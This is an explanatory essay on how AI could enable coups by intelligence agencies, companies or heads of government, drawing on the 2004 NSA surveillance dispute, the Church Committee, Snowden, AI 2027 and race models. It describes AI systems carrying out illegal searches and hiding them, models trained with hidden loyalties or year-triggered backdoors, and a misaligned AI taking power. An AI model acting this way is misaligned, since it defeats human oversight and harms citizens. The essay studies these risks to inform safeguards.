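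Seizing power takes fewer people than governing does. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025) opens with coups that use no AI. A few battalions have often been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. Chun Doo-hwan was head of the Defense Security Command, the South Korean army's intelligence agency, when he took control of the army in December 1979, and he later took control of the country. His agency tapped army telephones, so he could follow what commanders loyal to the government were planning, but he still had to persuade friendly generals to bring their troops into Seoul.

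### How an agency fits the three risk factors

Davidson and his co-authors think a takeover becomes easier when AI systems are loyal to a few leaders or have hidden loyalties, or when only a few people have access to the strongest capabilities.

**AI loyal to a few leaders.** An organisation can replace staff with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge, even when the orders are illegal. At a signals-intelligence agency, analysts must record a reason for searching the agency's data on citizens. If a director asked for a senator's phone records, a human analyst might object, tell an inspector general or call a reporter. An AI analyst that answered only to the director could run the search, record a plausible reason and tell nobody.

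Someone who controls training could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users or the law while secretly serving someone else. Models that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, a simple trigger like this is much easier to plant than a lasting loyalty to a person.

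Intelligence agencies have secretly rigged commercial products before. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages, and the full story did not become public until 2020. To rig a company's AI model in the same way, an agency would need access to the training process, by agreement or by hacking, and not just permission to test the model.

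A small group with exclusive access to an advanced model could use it to plan a takeover, break into networks, design weapons or find gaps in constitutional rules. An agency could also use it to search intercepted messages for people who were disloyal or open to blackmail, and to watch its overseers. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed computers used by Senate staff who were investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners. The Senate found out and the CIA's director apologised, but an agency with advanced AI might be able to hide such an intrusion.

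Secrecy laws make these risks worse in an intelligence agency than in an ordinary ministry, because employees can go to prison for telling the public about a classified programme.

### The Justice Department's refusal in 2004

A dispute over the NSA's secret surveillance programme is one of the best-documented cases of American officials refusing to go along with a classified activity. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the agency to listen to some international calls without warrants. The agency also collected bulk records of who phoned or emailed whom. Bush renewed the programme every few weeks, and each time the attorney general, John Ashcroft, certified that it was legal.

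Very few people could check that judgement. Until 2003 John Yoo was the only lawyer with access to the programme at the Office of Legal Counsel, which issues the Justice Department's legal opinions. Five inspectors general later found that Ashcroft had approved the programme for two and a half years without knowing exactly what it did beyond wiretapping, according to Lincoln Daily News.

After Yoo left, his successors Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin reviewed the programme and concluded that they could not defend all of it. The account of what happened next comes mainly from the sworn testimony of James Comey, then deputy attorney general, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-495*. About a week before the renewal deadline of 11 March 2004, Comey and Ashcroft agreed on a course of action. Within hours Ashcroft was in intensive care, and Comey took over his powers. On 9 March Comey told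 the White House that he would not certify the programme.

The next evening Ashcroft's wife learned that Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, and Alberto Gonzales, the president's lawyer, were on their way to the hospital. She told Ashcroft's chief of staff, who phoned Comey, and Comey got there before them. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, ordered the agents on guard not to let anyone remove Comey from the room.

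Gonzales arrived with an envelope and asked Ashcroft to approve the programme. Ashcroft lifted his head from the pillow, explained his objections in detail and said his opinion didn't matter because Comey was now the attorney general.

The White House renewed the programme the following day without the department's signature. Comey wrote a resignation letter. He believed Mueller was ready to leave too, and expected his own chief of staff and Ashcroft's to go. Card had heard that many people might resign. On 12 March Bush spoke privately with Comey and then with Mueller, and told them to do what was necessary to make the programme one Justice could certify.

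The refusal stopped the NSA's bulk collection of internet records for only about 16 weeks. According to a draft report by the agency's inspector general, quoted in emptywheel's *2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013), Bush withdrew the authority for the collection on 19 March, and the NSA stopped on 26 March. The agency and the Justice Department immediately began looking for another way to get the same authority, and the secret surveillance court granted it in mid-July.

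Other parts of the programme continued. According to an interpretation in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the department's lawyers had been willing all along to approve a narrower version. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reports that Congress later legalised some of the activities. The officials who threatened to resign were defending a legal limit and did not object to secret surveillance in general.

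Congress did not stop the programme either. Vice President Dick Cheney met congressional leaders that March, and Gonzales later testified that they had agreed it should continue. *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*, from Speaker Pelosi's office, says that Nancy Pelosi and two senators denied any such consensus. Pelosi had also written to the NSA's director about her concerns in October 2001. Her letter stayed classified until January 2006, so voters could not have known in 2004 that anyone disagreed.

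The most effective resistance came from outside the NSA. Some of its own staff had objected much earlier, including William Binney, a senior technical specialist who retired in October 2001, but the agency carried on without them.

### Which of those steps would survive automation?

If AI had done the staff's work in 2004, some of the refusals would have disappeared and others would have mattered less.

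| What people did | What might happen with AI staff |
|---|---|
| New lawyers reread the old legal opinions | An AI could find the same faults, if leaders asked it to look and it reported honestly |
| Ashcroft's wife and an aide raised the alarm | She could still phone, but there might be no human aide to pass on the warning |
| Comey refused to sign | He still could, if the law required a human signature |
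| Senior officials prepared to resign | They still could, but their departments would keep working |
| NSA staff shut down the internet collection | The system would obey whoever controlled its instructions |
| Officials talked to reporters | Fewer people would have anything to reveal |

Bush went ahead without the signature and gave way only when the Justice Department's leaders and the head of the FBI threatened to resign, eight months before an election. Even with advanced AI, such resignations would embarrass a president as long as humans ran the departments and could explain why they had left. But the president would have less reason to fear that the departments' work would stop, because AI could continue it.

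The last row of the table may matter most, because an automated programme might have had no one like Thomas Tamm to expose it. Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, phoned The New York Times in 2004 with what he had picked up about the programme. The newspaper delayed its story for about a year at the White House's request, then published it in December 2005. Benjamin Wittes notes in *James Comey's Damning Testimony* (2007) that the outline of the hospital confrontation was also public well before Comey described it under oath.

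AI could also refuse unlawful orders if its developer trained it to, and it might be harder to bribe or frighten than a person. But thousands of copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, without the disagreement there would be among a thousand employees. And if the people in charge can retrain the model or replace it with a more obedient one, they can end its refusal.

### What the Church Committee and Snowden revealed

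In 1975, after press reports of illegal spying on Americans, the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that agencies had investigated many people whom nobody suspected of a crime and regularly collected personal and political information of no legitimate interest to the government.

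The NSA and its predecessors obtained copies of millions of telegrams from three companies. The CIA opened more than 200,000 letters. Through a programme called COINTELPRO, the FBI tried to disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations, and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. The COINTELPRO study in the committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* has a section headed "Legal Restrictions Were Ignored".

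Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls under orders from the surveillance court. Another programme, PRISM, obtained foreign targets' messages from American internet companies, including messages Americans had sent to those targets.

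| Practice | Began | Exposed | Years unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 30 |
| CIA opening of letters | 1953 | About 1975 | 22 |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 15 |
| Bulk collection of phone records | 2001 | 2013 | 12 |
| PRISM | 2007 | 2013 | 6 |

The 12-year figure for phone records counts the time until the government confirmed the programme. USA Today had described it in 2006, but officials would not confirm the report, and few legislators could discuss it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not lawfully say why.

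Outsiders and disobedient insiders ended much of the secrecy. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO by stealing files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania. Reporters prompted the Church Committee's investigation, and Snowden copied NSA documents without permission. All of them depended on evidence that a person could read and carry away.

The reforms were substantial after 1976 and narrower after 2013. Both houses of Congress created permanent intelligence committees, and a 1978 law required the government to get warrants from a new secret court for much of its national security surveillance inside the country. A 2015 law ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which the secret court had repeatedly approved, and left the records with the phone companies. But in 2018 and 2024 Congress renewed the law that authorised PRISM.

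These cases are good evidence that secret surveillance can continue for years and spread from foreign enemies to domestic critics, but they provide little evidence about coups. Neither the committee nor Snowden's documents revealed an agency planning to take over the government, and presidents left office when their terms ended or, in Richard Nixon's case, when he lost his party's support.

Nixon's experience also shows how much a president depended on the agencies' cooperation. In July 1970 he approved a plan by his aide Tom Huston for more burglaries, mail opening and wiretaps against domestic radicals. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, objected, partly to protect his own agency, and Nixon withdrew his approval within days. The CIA went on opening letters anyway. Those agencies needed thousands of people for surveillance, so the fact that they never attempted a coup is weak evidence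 about what an agency would do if it needed only a few dozen.

### The committee in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about one possible future, in which a small group gains this kind of power without an armed assault. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario. When they published it, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later.

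The story's leading company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose models automate AI research. The government becomes closely involved as the models improve. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues and a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, kills everyone. In the other, the United States combines its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and builds a superintelligence that follows instructions.

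AI 2027 describes an ending in which the AI takes its orders from an oversight committee of OpenBrain leaders and senior government officials, who end up with power over the fate of humanity. The committee uses this power fairly well and releases the AI to the public, but nothing requires it to. Citizens have no practical way to remove the committee's members, because the AI that could enforce a change obeys the committee.

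The group behind the scenario has since called this concentration of power an undesirable part of the ending. Still, a committee is safer than one person if its members can block each other. A director with sole control of the model would not have to persuade anyone, and neither would a committee member who had secretly made the model loyal to them.

The ending also relies on OpenBrain having no close American rival. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026) changed that assumption because several companies were by then competing for the lead. Its new scenario gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind, which would leave a secret committee less time to act before someone else had a comparable system.

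### What would stand in an agency's way?

The armed forces are the most obvious obstacle. As an intelligence agency, the NSA commands none of the United States' about 1.3 million active-duty troops, although its director has usually also led the military's Cyber Command. Hacking a radio network can confuse an army but doesn't make soldiers obey. This obstacle is strong while people carry the weapons, but it would weaken if the military came to rely on drones and robots that one agency could take over remotely. The agency would need only enough of them to hold the capital while everyone else hesitated.

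Courts can declare an order illegal, but someone has to bring a case and someone has to obey the ruling. In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to the law behind PRISM, because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was intercepting their messages. Snowden's documents appeared four months later. A case can also last for years. Larsen, whose group wants to slow AI development, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the changes should take perhaps a decade rather than a single year. Judges and legislators could do much more in a decade.

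Rival agencies have more inside knowledge than courts do, and they have their own reasons to resist. Hoover blocked Nixon's plan, and Mueller told his agents not to let anyone remove Comey from Ashcroft's hospital room. The Commerce Department's export order in June 2026 cut off the NSA's access to Mythos 5, though nobody intended it as a check on the agency. Such rivalry helps only if the other agencies have comparable AI. If they all used one model with a hidden loyalty, they might look independent but act together. A president can also replace the heads of several agencies at once.

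American federalism spreads power further. States run elections, about 18,000 separate bodies employ police officers, and governors command National Guard troops until the president calls them into federal service. Plotters in Washington would not automatically control any of these, but they might not need to at first, because the federal government controls the currency, the armed forces and much of the money that states spend. Britain and Israel have fewer regional barriers. In China, where the Communist Party also controls the courts and local governments, an agency's main obstacle would be other parts of the Party.

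An agency that relies on a company's model also needs the company's staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. More recently, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude. But employees can only object to work they know about, and an agency with its own copy of the weights would depend on them less. With automated AI research, it could eventually do without the company's researchers too.

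A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* raised a different obstacle. Anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with a great deal of power and couldn't easily use humans to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, lose control of the system and leave everyone worse off.

### Agency, company or head of government?

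*How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. An intelligence agency would struggle to lead any of these but could contribute to all of them.

| | Intelligence agency | AI company | Head of government |
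|---|---|---|---|
| Control of training | Little, unless it runs the project | Most | Little, unless the state takes over |
| Lawful command of force | Little or none | None | Often great |
| Data on citizens | Intercepted messages, files | Customers' conversations | Whatever agencies supply |
| Protection from scrutiny | Secrecy laws | Trade secrets | Power to classify, party loyalty |
| Claim to obedience | From its own staff | From its own staff | From the whole government |

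A company has the best opportunity to insert a hidden loyalty because it trains the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to an unreleased system and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. Members of the AI Futures Project gave personal guesses of between 2% and 20% for the chance that a chief executive becomes a dictator through AI, if humans keep control of it. The wide range reflects how little evidence there is about a situation without precedent. A company's leaders would also have to get weapons or win over the state's own forces, while a government can raid their offices and cut off their electricity.

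A head of government already has lawful authority, and so has less power left to seize. Officials tend to obey a president's orders unless they are clearly illegal, and secret legal opinions can make illegality hard to see. A president lacks the technical means to take more power, but an agency with a capable model could supply them. Without any use of troops, the agency could identify likely leakers, find damaging material on opponents and advise on which rules to bend.

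This partnership seems more dangerous than an agency acting alone. Bush's surveillance programme had some of its elements: a presidential order, an agency willing to carry it out and a legal opinion that hardly anyone was allowed to read. Comey and his colleagues could interrupt it because the White House had let a few more lawyers see what the NSA was doing and still needed their cooperation. Proposals to protect against AI-enabled coups mostly try to preserve that need for cooperation, for instance by requiring several people to approve sensitive uses of a model.

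## Would a single state project make the international race safer or more dangerous?

A single state project could make AI development safer if it replaced several companies that were cutting corners to beat one another. A secret project that ran alongside those companies would not have this benefit, because they would all keep racing with one more competitor. A state project could also push China into starting its own project or sabotaging the American one.

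### The case for one project

Companies competing to release the best model have a reason to shorten their safety tests. A single project could spend an extra three months on testing without losing customers to a domestic rival. Merging the projects would also leave fewer developers who could make a catastrophic mistake. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). But the companies use similar methods and could all miss the same fault, so merging them would probably help less than this figure suggests.

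A single project would have fewer networks to guard, and the government could protect it as it protects its own secrets. Terrorists and small states would have fewer chances to steal the model weights, because fewer organisations would hold them.

Pooling the country's chips would speed up the project. This could make development more cautious, because a bigger lead leaves more time for safety work, as Bostrom argued in his analysis of openness.

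### What could cancel the benefits

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this case in detail in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and doubts much of it. The paper covers racing, security and the concentration of power.

Competition between AI companies can improve safety as well as harm it. Companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer. Regulation could also prevent some corner-cutting without merging the companies. Forethought therefore expects a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much.

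The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. China might centralise its own development in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. A national project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they would also find it harder to order a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

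Better security might provoke more serious attacks before the defences were ready. A very large project would also have many staff and buildings to protect. Instead of centralising, the government could give several companies strong security or require them to pay for it themselves. Forethought thinks centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China, which has the most skill and would have the strongest motive.

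Forethought is most worried that a single project would concentrate power. When several companies compete to sell AI, everyone else gets access to it, and each company has the expertise and the motive to expose another's misconduct. A single project would have no such competitors. It would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, since there is only one president to deal with. Its designers could require it to share models with companies that sell access to the public, but it could abandon that policy later without losing business to rivals, as a company would if it stopped selling its best models.

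Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but it calls this very uncertain. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and says a higher estimate could change its conclusion. It could also be wrong about whether governments can secure several companies or regulate them well. It thinks how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. It later published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which explores a joint project between governments as an alternative, though Forethought does not plan to continue most of that work.

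All of this applies to a project that other countries know about. A secret project could not sell its best models openly or let outside experts examine them, so it would lose the protections Forethought considers most useful against concentrated power.

### A model in which ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a formal argument that secrecy can reduce the danger. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

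Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to it, where e is the teams' enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the Nash equilibrium, each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others are doing.

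For example, take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** Each team has a 50% chance of winning. Giving up one percentage point of safety would raise that chance by half a point, but it would also add half a point of disaster risk. Neither team gains by cutting corners, so both choose complete safety and the risk is zero.
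- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Its best safety level is half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability is 4/3 on average, so its average safety level is 2/3. The risk of disaster is 33%.
- **Everyone knows everything.** The leading team's safety level equals its lead over the other team, up to a maximum of 1. It takes large risks in a close race and none if it is far ahead. On average the risk is 42%.

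Applying the paper's formulas to other cases shows how much the number of teams and their enmity matter. The maximum capability is still 2.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

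These races are safer with fewer teams and with less enmity between them. The effect of fewer teams supports merging companies, but a merger could also raise enmity. Suppose five developers with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1. If every team knew the others' capabilities, the risk would fall only from 45% to 42%, because the added enmity would cancel almost all the benefit of having fewer teams.

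The argument for secrecy is weaker than the first column suggests. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to total ignorance because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A project near success would know much more about its own abilities, even if it hid them from rivals. We should therefore compare the last two columns, where secrecy lowers the risk by at most nine points.

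Secrecy can raise the risk. If precautions slow a team down a lot and skill matters little, a weak team can win by skipping them. In a model with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

The model also assumes that teams know how many competitors they have and how capable those competitors are. But a secret project can make its rivals fear that it is further ahead than it is. American and British scientists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first, but the German programme never came close. If they had known that, they would have had less reason to hurry.

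Finally, the model leaves out sabotage between teams and help from outsiders in finding faults. Its basic calculation also leaves out agreements to slow down, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need. Adding any of these could reverse the result. The model gives a good reason to withhold some test scores during a close race, but it does not justify hiding an entire project.

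### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They accept two assumptions for the sake of argument. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Their argument then runs as follows:

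1. If the United States is close to such an advantage, China and Russia must regard its project as a threat to their survival.
2. If they can steal the research, they can keep up, and the United States loses much of its lead.
3. If they can't steal it, they have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
4. An advantage over every other military probably requires extremely fast progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system.
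5. Even if the United States keeps control, the few people in charge have a similar advantage over everyone else in the country and could end its democracy.

The United States could avoid much of the risk of war if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. It could also avoid much of the risk if its rivals thought they might win, but a race that close would leave no spare time for safety.

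The remaining option is to keep the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely to work because rivals can watch power use, supply chains and researchers. They may be too confident, since a government could hide a training run inside a commercial data centre. But even a small chance of discovery matters if rivals could respond by attacking a nuclear-armed country.

In one war game, the countries falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players risk nothing in a game, and real governments have been more cautious. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither government went ahead. A rival would probably try spying, hacking or economic pressure before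 it bombed an American data centre.

### Would both sides rather stop?

If Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers, neither country should want to race if it trusts the other not to. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with a game in which each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too. (If that chance is p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/9.) If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, that chance would have to be above 50%. The points are invented, so they can't show how much trust real governments would need.

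In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse that decision. Inspections could help achieve this, but an undeclared project would make it harder because each side would have to allow for what it couldn't see.

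But American leaders might be confident that they could control a superintelligence and use it well. They would then prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and would race even if they fully trusted China to hold back. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard superintelligence is to control and how its owners would behave.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world through AI. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run or disrupt a data centre's power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. A country that expected this would have little to gain from trying to get far ahead.

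"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI powers already deter one another from seeking dominance because each can threaten to sabotage the others' projects. It recommends making this deterrence more stable by agreeing on what would provoke each response, building data centres away from cities and giving rivals some ability to check what is happening inside them. It also warns that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke countermeasures. Eric Schmidt, one of its three authors, chairs the think tank that suggested a government AGI cluster on a military base, so some of the same people can argue both for a state project and against provoking rivals.

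Not everyone thinks the threat would deter. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed changes he thought the plan needed to work as deterrence, and the political scientist Michael Mazarr wrote a separate commentary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both for their different views and warns that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

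A rival would find it hard to decide when to act. A missile launch is sudden and satellites can detect it, but AI improves through many training runs that look alike from outside. The most obvious limit would be fully automated AI research, but a rival would need access to internal records to know when a project had crossed it, and might then have only weeks to respond. An earlier limit, such as the size of a data centre, would be easier to observe but would also apply to ordinary commercial projects.

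Mistaken attacks could be common. Suppose ten out of 100 suspicious projects are real attempts to gain a decisive lead. Analysts who recognise 80% of the real attempts and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects would flag eight real attempts and nine harmless projects. If all 17 were attacked, more than half of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

Covert sabotage is also a poor warning, because the target may not recognize it. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, and the operators did not at first know why the machines were failing. The attack delayed Iran's enrichment work but did not persuade Iran to stop. The staff of an AI project could similarly mistake sabotage for a software fault, restore their last saved copy of the model and carry on.

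A secret project weakens deterrence by sabotage, which requires much of the openness that such a project would try to avoid. If rivals don't know about the project, they make no threat and its leaders aren't deterred. If they suspect it exists but can't find it, they may attack the data centres they can see. They may also attack early, in case they can't find the project later. A country without a secret project would struggle to prove that it didn't have one unless it let inspectors in.

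### When would a lead be decisive?

Being first with a weapon does not guarantee domination. The United States still had a monopoly on atomic bombs in 1948, but it had only about 50, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin anyway. The monopoly ended before the United States could use it to control its main rival.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would do better only if it improved military power too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating.

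Preventing nuclear retaliation would be extremely difficult. A missile defence that stopped 99% of 1,000 warheads would still let ten through. An attacker could also try to find every submarine and mobile launcher, or disable the enemy's communications before anyone could order a launch. But it could not fully test such a plan beforehand, and it could lose several cities if it made a single mistake, so even a country with far better AI might not risk attacking.

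A lead also has to last long enough to use. If a country is 12 months ahead but needs three years to build a missile defence, its rival will have comparable AI long before the defence is ready. If AI cut the construction time to six months, the country would have six months left to use the defence. Hacking could take much less time because it needs no new factories, so it is the most likely source of a sudden advantage. A cyberattack would be decisive only if the victim could neither restore its systems nor strike back by other means.

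Katzke and Futerman doubt that a slowly growing lead would become decisive, partly because rivals would see it coming. That reasoning is weaker for a secret project, which could build up an advantage over several years without provoking a response, as long as its discoveries didn't leak and no competitor made them independently.

Forethought suggests ways to stop the leading project from getting far ahead. Outsiders could oversee what it trains and how it uses its models. A rule could require it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell other developers the weights of models that took a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). None of these measures can work if nobody outside the project knows it exists. They would also do nothing to reassure China if all the buyers were Western.

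### Where US–China talks stand

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but have not agreed to limit superintelligence projects or inspect each other's data centres. At an earlier meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and complained about export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

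The United States and China held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the White House gave no opening date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it.

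Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He wanted them to use it to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models and set up the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. It is not publicly clear whether officials held the promised exchange or whether the channel is now running.

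Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The written statements did not mention this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

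In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo says a working channel would also require each government to first make its big AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country.

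Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would help least with a secret state project, because reporting an accident might require the government to admit that the project existed. The government might stay silent instead, and the other country would have to guess whether the attack on its networks was deliberate.

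## What rules could keep a secret state project accountable?

Most AI laws exempt national security, so a secret state project would answer mainly to the bodies that already oversee intelligence agencies. These bodies can ask for almost anything, but they have to know what to ask for, and the law rarely sets a deadline for telling them about a new capability.

### Laws that stop at national security

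The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive AI law in any large market, but its scope clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so it covers contractors as well as agencies. Part of the reason, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states.

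A company that sells one model for both civilian and security work must still follow the Act. But the recital, as published by the data protection firm DATUREX, adds that this obligation should not affect how security bodies use the model.

The Act would still apply if an agency lent its model to the police to investigate ordinary crimes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* also argues that other laws may narrow the national security exclusion, and that national security is hard to separate from public security. In 2020 the EU's highest court applied privacy law to national rules that made telecommunications companies hand data to intelligence agencies. If a European government ordered a company to help with a secret project, the company might therefore have grounds for a challenge, but nobody would have the same grounds if an agency trained a model on its own computers.

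The Council of Europe's AI convention has a wider aim, covering both public and private bodies at every stage from an AI system's design to its retirement, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The United States, Britain and Israel signed it in September 2024, according to the European Commission (2025). But Article 3 excludes national defence and lets countries exempt work that protects their national security. That work must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but the convention gives outsiders no way to inspect it. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes such exemptions as a usual concession for getting many nations to agree.

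Some American state laws come closer in one respect, because they cover models that a company has not released. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. However, a state cannot regulate a federal agency's own operations. It can regulate a contractor, but the contractor could not lawfully include classified information in a report to the state.

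Congress has passed a few rules for the agencies themselves. The defence act for 2026 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI works and whether it is safe and lawful (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*). Toh describes this framework as "threadbare" compared with guidance the Biden White House issued in 2024, which called for independent reviews and ways for staff to report problems. That guidance also let agencies waive its safeguards, and as of December 2025 it was unclear whether it would remain in force.

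### Who oversees secret programmes now

American law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of both houses "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are planning. The law sets no fixed deadline for reporting, and the administration decides which activities are significant.

The rules for covert action are stricter. The president must approve each operation in writing and normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before it starts. If he tells only eight congressional leaders, he must give the other committee members a general description, and after 180 days he must either inform them fully or explain again why not. But covert action means secretly influencing events abroad, which doesn't include training a model in the United States. These rules would apply only if an agency used the model in such an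 operation.

Inspectors general can demand documents and question staff inside an agency. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation by his department's inspector general on national security grounds, as long as Congress is told within 30 days. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

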